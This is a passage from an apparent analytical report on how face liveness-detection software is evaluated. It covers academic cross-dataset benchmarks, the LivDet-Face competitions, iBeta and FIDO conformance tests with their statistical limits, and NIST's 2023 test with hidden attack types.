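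The averages are less comparable than they look because researchers set the threshold differently. Feng and colleagues set theirs where the two error rates are equal on the test data. Someone installing the software at a new site could not do this, because it requires labelled attacks from that site. *DIME* sets the threshold for its own models using only data from the three training datasets, which is stricter, but takes the figures for competing methods from those methods' own papers. The test sets are also small. MSU-MFSD has only 70 genuine videos, so wrongly rejecting one more adds about 0.7 points to the error on that dataset. Differences of about a point between methods may well be meaningless.

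The low averages also depend on training with three datasets. In a comparison by Feng and colleagues, training on only MSU-MFSD and Replay-Attack raised SSAN's error from 10.0% to 30.0% on CASIA-FASD and from 13.7% to 29.4% on OULU-NPU. The error of their own model rose less, from 4.5% to 8.3% on CASIA-FASD and from 7.4% to 12.1% on OULU-NPU.

### Outside the four datasets

The attacks in all four datasets are only prints and screens, so the protocol tests new cameras, rooms and people but hardly any new kinds of attack. *From Intuition to Investigation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a wider test, which trains a model only on CelebA-Spoof and tests it on eleven other datasets. The paper's model, TAR-FAS, gives a quick first answer and then calls image tools, such as a zoom or a texture filter, before it decides. Several of these tools compute the same hand-picked features that the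 early programs used.

TAR-FAS had the lowest average error, 7.5%, compared with 11.3% for I-FAS. The table below groups their results by dataset to show where each model gained. The mask group averages HiFiMask and two other datasets of 3D masks. SiW is listed separately because, although it contains only prints and screens, it is not one of the four datasets.

| Model | The four standard datasets | SiW | Three mask datasets |
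|---|---|---|---|
| FLIP | 17.6% | 11.0% | 18.1% |
| I-FAS | 7.7% | 4.0% | 17.7% |
| TAR-FAS | 6.5% | 8.4% | 7.8% |

I-FAS cut FLIP's error by more than half on prints and screens, including on SiW, but made almost no difference on masks. The standard protocol would have shown the improvement on prints and screens but not the lack of one on masks. It would also have missed most of TAR-FAS's gain, which was on masks. TAR-FAS's error on HiFiMask was still 18.0%, compared with 28.2% for I-FAS. CelebA-Spoof contains paper masks, so masks were not entirely new to any of these models.

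I-FAS's error rose from 1.3% in the standard protocol to 11.3% in the wider test, which changed both the training data and the test data. When trained on CelebA-Spoof and tested on only the four standard datasets, I-FAS had an error of 7.7%, so a good part of the rise came from the change in training data and the rest from harder tests.

Training on synthetic data has so far produced larger losses of accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained their model only on SynthASpoof, a synthetic dataset, and tested it on the four real datasets. Its average error was 21.4%, still the lowest among the methods they compared.

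### The LivDet-Face competitions

Competition organisers can collect new pictures and withhold them from entrants. According to *Review of Face Presentation Attack Detection Competitions* (2021), LivDet-Face 2021 was the first face competition to provide no training data, so entrants had to use whatever public or private data they had. Thirty teams registered, and the organisers received ten programs for images and six for video.

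*Face Liveness Detection Competition (LivDet-Face)* (Igene, Hossain and colleagues, 2024) describes the competition's second edition, run jointly by Clarkson University in the US and the Idiap Research Institute in Switzerland. The organisers again supplied no training set beyond a few examples. They grouped the attacks into nine types and did not tell entrants about two of them, high-quality 3D masks and replayed videos of genuine people. NIST had also used undisclosed attack types in its 2023 test. Three types were new to the competition: a face projected onto a flat surface, a face projected onto a white 3D mask, and bobblehead dolls of real people. The paper's conclusion instead lists five new types: the two kinds of projection, silicone masks, replayed videos and prints, but not bobbleheads.

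Each program gave a score from 0 to 100, and the organisers announced in advance that 50 would be the threshold. They ranked the programs by the average of the share of genuine users rejected and the share of all attacks accepted. The results below are for four of the nine image programs.

| Entry | Genuine users rejected | All attacks accepted | Highest rate for one attack type | Average error |
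|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous winner | 1.3% | 8.5% | 35.1% (flat projections) | 4.9% |
| IDLiveFace | 10.6% | 0.5% | 2.4% (prints) | 5.5% |
| WVU, version 2 | 18.9% | 0.9% | 14.4% (bobbleheads) | 9.9% |
| UNLJ-FRI-FE | 98.3% | 5.2% | 28.6% (cloth masks) | 51.7% |

The winner accepted more than a third of the flat projections. More than half of the 15,277 attack images were replays, which it handled well, so the pooled figure reflected little of this weakness. If the organisers had used the worst attack type instead, as ISO/IEC recommends for security, the winner's average error would have been 18.2% and IDLiveFace's 6.5%, which would have switched the order of the top two. The winner of the video category similarly accepted 26.9% of flat projections, although its average error was 4.1%.

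Older attacks were sometimes harder to detect than new ones. The winning image program detected every bobblehead but accepted 12.7% of printed photos, the oldest type of attack.

Several entries rejected too many genuine users for any operator to accept. UNLJ-FRI-FE, trained on 3DMAD, a mask dataset of 17 people filmed with a single type of camera, rejected nearly every real user in the competition. Some of these rejections may have been failures to detect a face, which the organisers counted as errors, but the result is what one would expect from a network that had overfitted to one laboratory's recordings. A different threshold might have made some entries usable, but an operator with no data from the new setting would not know which threshold to choose.

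The only complete system in the competition, from the German company Dermalog, used a thermal camera and a depth camera. It rejected none of 33 genuine presentations and accepted 5 of 80 attacks, all of them 3D masks. The sample is too small to show much more than that the extra sensors did not stop every mask.

### Generalisation or familiarity

Low error on the standard protocol could mean that the software works on unfamiliar data, or that researchers have learned what works on four particular datasets. Although the rules keep the test dataset out of training, researchers can still see which ideas do well on it, and they have been testing ideas on the same four datasets for years. A method that did badly on them would probably be hard to publish.

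Familiarity cannot be the whole explanation, though, because I-FAS kept its lead over FLIP on SiW, which lies outside the protocol. Progress in recognising prints and screens through new cameras seems real. The evidence of progress is much weaker for new kinds of attack, where the two models performed about equally well.

Defenders of the benchmarks mostly defend a more limited use of them. *Grounding-Aware Judge Reward Reinforcement Learning for Out-of-Domain Face Anti-Spoofing* (2026) validates its model on outside datasets because they reveal reliance on shortcuts. A fixed test also lets researchers change one thing and measure the effect. *DIME* compared two ways of pretraining on the same images and found errors of 11.3% and 8.1%, a difference that would mean little if the models had been tested on different fakes. Howard and colleagues call public datasets important for developing the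 technology and for common benchmarks.

This is a good defence of using benchmarks to compare methods, but not of using the average error on them to predict error in use. The gap between 1.3% and 28.2% for one model shows how far off such a prediction could be. Howard and colleagues see limited value in public datasets for judging commercial products, because developers can train on them. They think such tests need new recordings that simulate real use, or data that the testers have withheld from developers.

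## Laboratory conformance tests and what a pass means

A testing laboratory can avoid one weakness of public datasets by making its own fakes, which developers cannot train on. The laboratory presents these fakes to a finished product. If the product rejects enough of them, the laboratory issues a letter that the vendor can show to customers. Most businesses and some government bodies require this kind of test for the biometric products they consider, according to *PAD Testing* (2022), a guide from iBeta, one of the US laboratories that run the tests. The letters cite an international standard, ISO/IEC 30107-3, but the laboratory decides which attacks to try and how many may succeed.

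### What the standard covers

ISO/IEC 30107-3 is the testing part of the standard on presentation attacks. It sets out how to assess liveness detection and report the results, defines error rates such as APCER and IAPAR, and classifies known attack types. Its scope excludes injection attacks and the overall security of a system (ISO, 2023).

The standard sets no pass marks and no levels of attack difficulty. Its "levels" describe how much of the product is under test: the liveness check alone, the capture device, or the whole system with matching. Paravision, which sells face recognition and liveness software, points out that iBeta set its own attack levels and thresholds, which became a de facto standard as more vendors took the tests. Gail Audette of iBeta explains in *Biometric PAD testing benefits from government certification and level playing field*, an article on the trade news site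 Biometric Update, that the laboratory originally based its levels on levels A, B and C, which Stephanie Schuckers had proposed.

A universal pass mark would be hard to set. ISO warns that error rates depend on the artefacts, the application, the test method and the tester, and that a second laboratory may not be able to reproduce the first's results. A 1% limit on errors would be easier to meet at a laboratory that makes poor masks than at one that makes good ones.

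For the same reason, no product can be "ISO certified" for liveness detection. iBeta tells clients that the standard contains no limit that would amount to certification. It also says that NIST, which oversees the accreditation of US biometrics laboratories, does not allow iBeta or its clients to claim that ISO has certified, approved or endorsed a product. They may say only that a product conforms or complies with the standard. The accreditation is given to the laboratory and covers its competence to test by the standard's methods.

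Vendors still use the word "certified". Vendhan's *ISO/IEC 30107-3 PAD Level 2*, a buyer's guide from the biometrics company Identy.io, describes the company's face technology as "independently certified" to the standard's Levels 1 and 2 by iBeta. Laboratories have added to the confusion. The iBeta guide that rules out ISO certification also opens by crediting ISO with the two levels, and in its letters iBeta declares a product "in compliance with Level 2" straight after naming the standard.

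### iBeta's first two levels

An iBeta test begins with a readiness review, in which the laboratory studies the product and decides which attack types are relevant to it, and clients cannot choose the attacks. Cooperating volunteers then supply good photos and videos of themselves, so the testers never have to work from blurry pictures taken at a distance.

The tests follow a fixed sequence, which Biometric Update's *Miaxis fingerprint biometrics pass iBeta Level 1 PAD evaluation* describes for a fingerprint reader. For each attack type, the testers make one genuine presentation and then three attacks, and repeat this until they have made 50 genuine presentations and 150 attacks or eight hours have passed. They include the genuine presentations to check that the product still accepts real users.

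The figures below come from iBeta's 2022 guide and apply to tests of liveness detection alone.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical fakes | Photographs, paper masks, short videos on a phone or laptop screen | Silicone, latex or resin masks, 3D animation |
| Attack types | 6 | 5 |
| Material cost per type | Up to $30 | Up to $300 |
| Volunteers | 10 | 10 |
| Attacks in total | 900 | 750 |
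| Limit on accepted attacks | 0% | 1% |
| Duration | 4–6 weeks | 6–8 weeks |

A product must pass Level 1 before it can attempt Level 2. If the test includes matching, iBeta uses six volunteers and 60 attacks of each type, for a total of 360 attacks at Level 1 and 300 at Level 2.

The number of attacks has not changed since 2022. For fingerprint products, iBeta's *Miaxis PAD Level 1 Confirmation Letter* (2025) reports 900 attacks, and iBeta's *Miaxis PAD Level 2 Confirmation Letter* (2026) reports 750, with 150 for each of five types. iBeta's *Ghuangzhou Pixel Solutions PAD Level 2 Confirmation Letter* (2026), for a face product, also reports 750. None of the three products accepted any attacks.

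It is less clear whether iBeta still allows 1% at Level 2. Paravision gives the laboratory's threshold as 0% without distinguishing between levels, and a letter that reports no accepted attacks is consistent with either threshold. The 2022 guide does not specify whether the 1% applies to each attack type or to the total. If it applied to the total, a product could accept seven of the 750 attacks and still pass. If all seven used the same kind of mask, the error rate for that mask would be 4.7%.

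The letters omit how often the product rejected genuine users. iBeta reports this rate in a final report, which the vendor can choose to publish. According to Paravision, iBeta often sets the limit at 15% and many vendors never reveal their figure. Someone comparing two letters that both report an APCER of 0% cannot tell whether one product rejects one genuine user in seven.

### Level 3, retries and payment

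Level 2 was iBeta's highest test level for face products until June 2025, when it introduced Level 3. In the sponsored Biometric Update article *iBeta’s biometric presentation attack detection testing levels up*, iBeta's staff describe custom-made, hyper-realistic masks from around the world and artist-made pieces that imitate the movements an active check requires. The testers also adjust the lighting and surroundings to suit the product. iBeta relaxed the limits on cost and time, so testers can think longer about each attempt. Level 3 represents an attacker with plenty of money and detailed knowledge of the target.

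By August 2025, when Ingenium passed Paravision's software at its own Level 3, Biometric Update's *Paravision biometric liveness detection reaches PAD Level 3 in Ingenium evaluation* counted three laboratories with a third level: iBeta, Ingenium and BixeLab in Australia. BixeLab makes far fewer attempts than iBeta does at its lower levels. Biometric Update's *Oz Forensics passes Level 3 biometric PAD evaluation by BixeLab* reports that BixeLab used four types of fake imitating five consenting people, and that the product rejected all 100 attacks and accepted all 50 genuine attempts. Tailored masks are expensive, which probably makes large numbers of attacks impractical, so the test uses stronger attacks than the lower levels but provides weaker statistical evidence.

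At all three iBeta levels, a vendor whose product fails during the readiness review can try again twice. If the product fails during the test itself, the vendor can try again once and pays for the hours of testing before the failure. A single pass is weaker evidence when the vendor has more tries. iBeta publishes a list of passes, but buyers cannot tell from it how many attempts a product needed or which products never passed.

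Vendors pay for the tests. Paravision sees no conflict of interest, since somebody has to pay, and compares iBeta to the laboratories that approve electrical goods, which manufacturers also fund. The comparison is reasonable, though Paravision is an iBeta customer that passed Level 2 without an error of either kind. A vendor-funded laboratory could still publish more. The US government, which runs tests with volunteers and ordinary phones, publishes each entrant's error rates under an alias, including those of vendors that had already passed laboratory tests.

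### The FIDO Alliance's certification

Unlike ISO, the FIDO Alliance certifies products. It sets its own limits and accredits laboratories to do the testing, and its Biometric Secretariat must approve the attack types they choose. The Alliance's *FIDO Biometric Certification FAQ* argues that companies relying on a one-off evaluation by a single laboratory may not trust it enough. The Alliance is promoting its own programme here, but audits and shared requirements address ISO's worry that two laboratories may get different results.

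The Alliance runs one certification programme for biometric components built into sign-in devices, such as fingerprint readers and face unlock, and another, added in 2024, for software that compares a selfie with an identity document. For both, the laboratory uses fourteen attack types, six from the easier Level A and eight from the harder Level B, and must tailor four of the Level B types to the technology in the product. For each type, the testers make one fake of each of 15 people, 210 in all, and present each fake ten times. That comes to 150 attacks per type, as at iBeta, and 2,100 in total.

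In 2022 iBeta gave the FIDO Alliance's limits as 15% for Level 1 and 7% for Level 2. Both figures remain in version 4.1 of the requirements, which the Alliance's *Face Verification Resource Documentation* lists as active. But the level names have changed, and the selfie programme has an additional limit.

| Programme | Limit for each attack type | Most acceptances in 150 attacks | Limit across all types |
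|---|---|---|---|
| Components, BioLevels 1 and 1+ | 15% | 22 | None |
| Components, BioLevels 2 and 2+ | 7% | 10 | None |
| Selfie against identity document | 7% | 10 | 4% |

The plus signs mark a larger test of matching accuracy, with 245 people instead of 25. The limit across all types rules out products that are mediocre against every type. A product that accepted ten attacks of each type would pass the limit for each type, but its 140 acceptances would be well over the 84 that the Alliance allows in 2,100 attacks.

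The Alliance has changed its limits several times. A draft from January 2018 required rates below 20% for most attack types and below 50% for the rest. In 2020 the Alliance set a limit of 7%, and in 2021 it added a lower tier at 15%.

The Alliance's 15% limit looks lax beside iBeta's 0%, even though it applies to IAPAR, where matching also helps to stop fakes. The Alliance expects vendors to aim well below the limit, because results vary between tests and a system close to the limit could fail by chance.

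The Alliance is stricter than iBeta about rejecting genuine users. The vendor has to fix the threshold for the whole test, and the product must keep false rejections below 5% or 7%, depending on the level, with an allowance for sampling error. Passing one test doesn't imply passing the other. Software that rejected every attack but also 12% of genuine users could pass at iBeta under a 15% limit, but would fail the Alliance's test. Software that accepted five of 150 printed photos and rejected hardly any genuine users could be certified by the Alliance, but would fail iBeta's Level 1.

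Several details of the procedure affect how well a certificate predicts resistance to real attackers. Before using a fake, the laboratory must check its quality, for instance by showing that it gets past another system with no liveness detection. Otherwise, a low IAPAR might only reflect poor likenesses. The laboratory also gives the vendor the recipes and materials for the attacks well before the test. This is fair to the vendor and lets it fix weaknesses, but it also lets the vendor prepare for those particular fakes. If a product does not respond at all to a material, the testers can stop after three fakes and record 0%.

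The Alliance says its attack tests concentrate on fakes that require minimal expertise. For injection attacks on selfie checks, the vendor must document its protections, and the laboratory reviews the document but does not have to attempt an attack.

### What 150 failed attacks can show

At iBeta and under the FIDO Alliance's rules, a product that does perfectly against one attack type has rejected 150 attacks out of 150. Its observed error rate is 0%, but its true rate may be higher. If each attack had a probability p of success, independently of the others, the chance that all 150 would fail is

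(1 − p)^150

A mask that worked once in every hundred tries would therefore get through the test without a single success about 22% of the time. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a perfect result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^150 = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/150) ≈ 2.0%

The rule of three, a common shortcut, divides three by the number of trials, and 3 ÷ 150 also gives 2%. The test is therefore consistent with any true rate from zero to about 2%. Pooling the 900 attacks of a Level 1 test would lower the bound to 0.3%, but that bound would apply only to an attacker who picked one of the six attack types at random each time.

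The 2% upper bound assumes that the 150 attempts are independent, but iBeta's attempts come from ten people, with about 15 attempts each. A mask that fails once will probably fail the next 14 times too. In the extreme case, where every mask either always works or never does, the 150 attempts contain no more information than ten, and the upper bound is about 26%. The correct bound lies somewhere between 2% and 26%, and a letter that gives only totals doesn't include enough information to calculate it.

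The table shows both extremes for one attack type when the product accepts no attacks. The BixeLab figures are based on an assumed even split of the 100 attacks among the four types.

| Test | Attempts per type | People imitated | Upper bound if all attempts are independent | Upper bound if only people count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iBeta Levels 1 and 2, liveness only | 150 | 10 | 2.0% | 26% |
| iBeta Levels 1 and 2, with matching | 60 | 6 | 4.9% | 39% |
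| FIDO Alliance | 150 | 15 | 2.0% | 18% |
| BixeLab Level 3 | 25 | 5 | 11% | 45% |

When the FIDO Alliance measures false rejections, it accounts for the fact that one person's attempts are not independent. To estimate the uncertainty, the laboratory resamples the data at least 1,000 times, picking people at random first and then attempts by those people. If there are no errors, the Alliance counts people instead of attempts. In a test with 25 people who make ten attempts each, it divides 1.61, the numerator for an 80% upper bound, by 25 and gets 6.4%, just under its 7% limit.

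The same calculation for attacks would give 1.61 ÷ 15 = 10.7%, which is above the 7% limit. With only 15 people, then, even a product that rejected every fake of a given type could not demonstrate a rate below the limit. The Alliance avoids this problem by applying its attack limits to the observed rate, with no allowance for sampling error. A product that accepted ten attacks out of 150 would pass the 7% limit, although its true rate could be as high as 11% even if all the attempts were independent.

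More volunteers would narrow these ranges, but they would still share some test conditions. The letter for Guangzhou Pixel Solutions covers one version of an app on an iPhone 15 Pro Max. If the app struggles with the camera on a cheaper phone, the test could not have revealed it, however many faces the testers had imitated. Similarly, a laboratory whose masks all come from one maker could not find a weakness that only another maker's masks would expose.

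The bound also applies only to the attack types in the test. If a laboratory tries silicone, latex and resin masks and the product rejects them all, the calculation still puts no limit on the success rate of a fabric mask, because the laboratory never tried one. A tester may have good engineering reasons to expect the product to reject fabric masks too, for instance if it measures heat and the fabric blocks heat, but that confidence does not come from the 150 attempts.

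Testing more attack types does not entirely solve the problem. ISO gives the example of fake fingers, which vary in age, thickness, moisture and mixture, so a tester could define tens of thousands of attack types from existing materials. Measuring them all would take hundreds of thousands of presentations, and the results still would not apply to a new material.

### Reading a pass

Despite these limits, conformance tests filter out bad products. Any of the phones that Consumentenbond opened with a photo would almost certainly fail iBeta's Level 1, where photographs are a typical attack and a single successful attack means failure. Someone other than the vendor also chooses the attacks, and iBeta holds every vendor to the same requirements at a given time. A vendor's own test has neither safeguard. Paravision compares a pass to a safety mark on a computer, which shows that the machine meets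 a baseline but not which computer is faster. It wants tests hard enough to produce errors, since a test can't distinguish between two products that both score 0%.

Buyers can still misread a pass. In 2026 BixeLab published guidance on interpreting Level 3 results. Its main point, according to Biometric Update's *Level 3 biometric PAD tests are spiking, BixeLab offers guidance on interpretation*, is that a result holds for the particular fakes, test method and implementation that the laboratory used. BixeLab observed that people often compare or summarise results outside those conditions. For example, a vendor that passes Level 3 at BixeLab and another that passes at iBeta have been tested with different masks, in different numbers, under rules that each laboratory wrote.

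BixeLab also cautions, in Biometric Update's *BixeLab clarifies levels in biometrics testing, launches compliance platform*, that "a high level does not mean a more dangerous artefact". The levels reflect attack potential, a concept from Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of IT products. Attack potential takes account of factors such as the time and expertise an attack requires. A printed photo that opens an account is a bigger threat to most banks than a custom mask that does the same, because far more people can print a photo.

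A system that resists a difficult attack can still fail against an easy one, as when printed photos got past the LivDet-Face winner. iBeta requires Level 1 before Level 2, which helps, but the product can change between the two tests. Miaxis passed Level 1 with version 1.0.3 of its fingerprint software and Level 2 with version 1.0.9, so the two letters cover different versions.

Biometric Update's *Oz Forensics refreshes biometric PAD compliance with high accuracy in BixeLab test* reports that Oz Forensics returned to BixeLab to renew its Level 1 and 2 results for named versions of its software on iOS, Android and web browsers. The testers made just over 600 attacks with twelve kinds of fake, or about 50 of each. Even if all the attempts were independent, 50 rejections out of 50 would leave an upper bound of about 6% on the true success rate for that kind of fake. That is three times the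 bound from the 150 attempts at iBeta, although both labs use the same level names.

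## The NIST test with undisclosed attack types

The FIDO Alliance's laboratories give vendors the recipes for the fakes well before a test. In 2023 NIST invited developers to submit liveness software and ran it against nine types of attack without telling anyone beforehand what they were. That September, Ngan and colleagues published every entrant's results under the developer's name. They named three of the attack types and identified the other six only by number.

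### Hidden images and hidden attacks

Any developer in the world could submit up to two algorithms free of charge in January and February 2023. Forty-five developers submitted a total of 82. All 82 had a function for detecting impersonation, and 27 also had a separate function for detecting evasion. The developers sent compiled software, which NIST ran on its own computers against about 21,000 genuine presentations and 20,000 attacks. The attack total apparently counts 1,417 pictures twice, once in full and once cropped.

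NIST keeps the images secret in its other face tests too. In the AFCEA article *NIST Program Helps Unmask Facial Recognition Spoofers*, Patrick Grother of NIST says this makes the tests repeatable and fair. Secret images stop developers from training on the test data, but a developer who knows the test includes silicone masks can still collect some to train on. NIST therefore hid the attack types as well. It wanted software that can handle unknown attacks, and it pointed out that real attackers don't announce their methods.

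After seeing the results, NIST named the attack types that several developers could detect well. These were photos on paper or a tablet, flexible silicone masks that cover the whole head, and ordinary protective face masks, which count only as evasion.

Developers could have prepared for any of the unnamed types, because all nine were already described in public.

### Results by attack type

The table covers impersonation with still images. Within each column, the lowest figures in different rows may come from different algorithms. The tenth-lowest figure shows how quickly performance dropped off after the best algorithm.

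| Attack type | Images | Lowest APCER at 1% BPCER | Tenth-lowest APCER at 1% BPCER | Lowest BPCER at 1% APCER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photos, printed or on a tablet (Type 8) | 1,417 | 0% | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Silicone masks (Type 3) | 207 | 0% | 6% | 0.03% |
| Type 7, unnamed | 4,573 | 1.2% | 42% | 1.2% |
| Type 1, unnamed | 1,119 | 7% | 47% | 6.9% |
| Type 4, unnamed | 619 | 13% | 59% | 20% |

Four algorithms caught every photo while rejecting 1% of genuine users (a BPCER of 1%). At the same setting, the best algorithm against Type 4 let through about one attack in eight, and the tenth-best let through more than half. About half of the 82 algorithms missed at least 90% of Type 1 attacks at that BPCER.

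The zero error rate for silicone masks is less certain than the reported 0 ± 0 suggests. Ngan and colleagues calculated the margin by resampling the attack scores, and resampling a set with no errors always gives a margin of zero. Even if the 207 images were independent, the true rate could be as high as 1.4%.

No single algorithm in the NIST test could have scored better than 18% at a BPCER of 1% when judged by its worst attack type, as ISO/IEC advises. CyberLink's second algorithm, the only one below 18% on Type 4, let through 18% of Type 1 attacks. Biometric Update's *Biometric presentation attack detection shows maturity in NIST evaluation* concluded that the best software could give businesses confidence that they were catching most spoof attempts. That is true of the best algorithm for each impersonation type, but a business usually buys one algorithm and faces all the types.

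Biometric Update's *Alice gets high scores for PAD face biometric ID verification* treats 5% as the highest BPCER at which software is usable in production. With the threshold set to stop 99% of attacks, no algorithm met that limit for Type 1 or Type 4, and only one did for Type 7.

### Why the two rankings disagree

The two summary measures sometimes ranked the same algorithm very differently. One of iProov's two algorithms had the lowest BPCER on Type 1 attacks when APCER was fixed at 1%, but it accepted every Type 1 attack when BPCER was fixed at 1%.

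The likely reason is how NIST scored failures. The algorithm failed to process 1.6% of the genuine images, and NIST counted each failure as an attack with the top score of +1, so no threshold on the scale could bring BPCER below 1.6%. Reaching 1% required a threshold above +1, where the software accepts everything. The 100% is therefore weak evidence of how well iProov's software recognises Type 1, but an operator who could turn away at most 1% of genuine users could not have used the software as submitted.

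One of Aware's algorithms had the same problem, with 3.5% of genuine images unprocessed. According to ID Tech Wire's *Aware Outperforms in NIST’s FATE Presentation Attack Program*, the company announced that it ranked first in security for Type 4. The ranking was accurate, but the top-ranked algorithm rejected one genuine user in five, and customers could not find out what kind of attack Type 4 was.

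### The same pictures, a different question

The algorithms generally did worse on the impersonation attacks when NIST reused them in the evasion test. The lowest APCER for Type 4 at a BPCER of 1% was 13% for impersonation and 62% for evasion, on the same 619 images. CyberLink's second algorithm accepted 1% of silicone masks in the impersonation test and 60% in the evasion test.

Ngan and colleagues take this as evidence that developers design the two functions for different kinds of attack. A buyer who checks only that a vendor "took the NIST test" could therefore end up with a function that performs far worse than the one whose results were publicized.

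Type 5, which appears only in the evasion test, shows that an attack can defeat most products without being hard to detect. In early 2023, Kakao Brain, a South Korean developer, had one algorithm that caught all 256 images and another that missed 2%, while the next-best developer missed 34%. Kakao may have had examples of the attack in its training data, or its method may have suited this type by chance.

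### Cropping out the hands and the frame

Most pictures of photo attacks showed the edge of the paper or tablet and the hands holding it. NIST also tested versions zoomed in to hide both. The lowest APCER at a BPCER of 1% rose only from 0% to 0.5%, but the error rates of other leading algorithms rose much more.

| Algorithm | Task | Photos in full view | Photos cropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID R&D, second algorithm | Impersonation | 0% | 0.5% |
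| Idemia, second algorithm | Impersonation | 0% | 2.8% |
| Alice Biometrics, second algorithm | Impersonation | 0% | 6% or more |
| Kakao Brain, second algorithm | Evasion | 1.8% | 12% |
| Aware, second algorithm | Evasion | 8% | 31% |
| Face Direct, second algorithm | Evasion | 47% | 30% |

Four of the ten algorithms that best detected impersonation on full pictures were no longer in the top ten on cropped ones. Ngan and colleagues write that errors rose for every algorithm, but Face Direct's error fell in their evasion results.

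The comparison is close to a controlled experiment. Both versions have the same number of attack pictures and the same genuine pictures, and cropping removed mostly the surroundings of the face. The rise suggests that many algorithms relied partly on the frame and hands, the shortcut that Yu and colleagues warn about. It does not prove this for any one algorithm, because cropping also changes the size of the face in the picture, and that alone can make a neural network less accurate.

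Detecting a tablet's edge is a legitimate way to catch an attack, and Raha and Chae designed their software to do it. But an attacker can keep the edge out of the frame, so an operator should probably plan around the cropped figures rather than the full-view ones, which apply only when the edge is visible.

### Video instead of a still

For 747 presentations, NIST had both a video and a still from the same session. Several algorithms did better with video, which gives the software many frames and some movement to judge. At a BPCER of 1%, the impersonation APCER of STCON's first algorithm was 9% on stills and 3% on video, and that of Alice Biometrics's second was 12% on stills and 6% on video.

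The gains were uneven. Kakao's second algorithm got worse on impersonation, from 1% to 4%, and better on evasion, from 11% to 4%. Aware's second algorithm missed 68% of evasion attacks in stills and 81% in videos.

The impersonation comparison used only 79 attack videos, so each attack accounts for 1.3 percentage points, and Kakao's change from 1% to 4% amounts to about two attacks. The BPCER figures are even less reliable. An APCER of 1% allows no misses among 79 attacks, so the attack that is hardest for an algorithm to detect sets its threshold. HyperVerge's second algorithm went from rejecting all genuine stills to rejecting 7% of genuine videos, and a single difficult picture could account for most of that change. NIST also pooled the attack types here, and 54 of the 79 videos were replays, the easiest type to detect. The results support trying video where the capture allows it, but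 they don't support any particular estimate of the benefit.

### Combining four algorithms

Different algorithms missed different attacks, so Ngan and colleagues tested whether several together would miss fewer. The simplest combination would reject a presentation whenever any one of the algorithms objected. If each of four wrongly rejected a different 1% of genuine users, however, the combination would reject 4%. NIST instead added up the four scores and set one threshold on the total:

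combined score = s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄

If one algorithm misses a mask and scores it −0.5 while three others score it +0.6 each, the total is +1.3, which still indicates an attack. Likewise, if one algorithm gives a genuine user a slightly positive score, strongly negative scores from the other three keep the total negative.

The table gives the APCER at a BPCER of 1% for impersonation. For algorithms outside the top ten, the figure is a lower bound.

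| Attack type | CyberLink | ID R&D | Kakao | STCON | All four combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photos | ≥0.8% | 0% | 0.1% | ≥0.8% | 0% |
| Photos, cropped | ≥6% | 0.5% | 3.1% | 6% | 0% |
| Silicone masks | 1% | 2% | ≥6% | 0% | 0% |
| Type 7 | 1.2% | 42% | 6% | ≥42% | 0.6% |
| Type 1 | 18% | 10% | 7% | 13% | 0.4% |
| Type 4 | 13% | 42% | ≥59% | 19% | 10% |

Each of the four detectors did badly on at least one attack type, and combining them made up for most of these weaknesses. The largest gain was on Type 1, where all four were mediocre but apparently missed different images. On Type 4 the combination was only slightly better than CyberLink alone, and the margins of error overlap. Combining detectors helps only with errors they don't share, so the four may well have been missing many of the same Type 4 attacks.

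A combination of algorithms can also do worse than its best member. For evasion, NIST combined algorithms from Aware, CyberLink, Kakao and Onfido, which cut the error on Type 4 to 26%, from 62% for the best single algorithm. But on Type 5, where Kakao's algorithm made no errors on its own, the combination missed 4% because the three weaker algorithms diluted Kakao's result. On cropped photos the combination missed 15%, and five single algorithms did better.

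These results somewhat overstate what a buyer would achieve, because NIST picked the algorithms for their performance on the same images, and a buyer would have to choose before knowing which attacks to expect. The buyer would also need licences from four competing companies. Speed could be a problem too, since the four impersonation algorithms took about 11 seconds in total to process one image on NIST's servers, although they could run in parallel. Ngan and colleagues present the exercise as a proof of concept and did not try more sophisticated ways of weighting the scores.

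### What hiding the attack types costs

Keeping the names secret prevents developers from tuning their software to the test. It probably also keeps attackers from learning which publicly known method, labeled Type 4, got past the best software tested.

A bank may read that the best algorithm misses 13% of Type 4 attacks. Because NIST didn't disclose what the attack is, the bank can't tell whether it requires a few dollars or a professional mask maker, or whether an attacker would find its customers' accounts worth the effort. The bank also can't check whether a laboratory's conformance test covered the same attack. NIST named only types that developers detected well, so a summary that covers only the named types makes the technology look better than it was.

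NIST sent developers a report card after testing each algorithm, but a developer whose software failed on "Type 4" doesn't learn what kind of attack that was. This makes a quick fix harder and pushes developers towards broader methods, as NIST intended.

Although NIST did not disclose the attack types, the public already knew about them, so the test measured how well developers had covered known attacks. An attack that nobody had described could do better than Type 4. NIST also ran a fixed set of pictures once, without adapting them to the software, while a real attacker who fails can change the fake and try again.

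### What the test left out

NIST tested only passive software on stored images, without hardware checks, active checks or injection attacks, so its results do not apply to Face ID or to a banking app that runs its own active check.

The pictures came from a fixed colour camera, with one cooperative person in the middle of the frame. Selfies taken at arm's length in poor light might give higher error rates for genuine users. Ngan and colleagues made a first check for differences by race and sex among genuine users, and found that the differences varied by algorithm with no consistent pattern.

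NIST did not test face matching either, so a 7% APCER on Type 1 attacks does not mean that 7% of those attacks would open someone's account.

### Since 2023

The figures describe prototypes that developers submitted in early 2023. *NIST's Face Recognition + Analysis Evaluations* (Grother, 2025) announced a restart of the liveness test for the second half of 2025, with new datasets and more emphasis on BPCER. The slides also announced a guideline on how to connect laboratory tests with tests of deployed systems. As of early December 2026, no newer results appear to be public.

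NIST has continued other tests. Its web page *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016), last updated in April 2025, lists the tests to which developers can submit new software every four months, and liveness detection is not among them. NIST's *FATE MORPH*, which covers software that detects pictures blended from two people's faces, had an accuracy table from January 2026.

More recent liveness results come from other organisers. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* covers a US government test with volunteers, and *DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing* (Singal, 2026) covers its successor. *Mitek's passive liveness impresses in biometric image benchmark* (Jadhav, 2026) reports on a university research centre's test of passive software, and the vendor Incode says it won the video category of LivDet-Face 2026. None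 of these results can show whether software can now detect NIST's Type 4 attack, because outside testers don't know what it is.

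## US government tests with volunteers and ordinary phones

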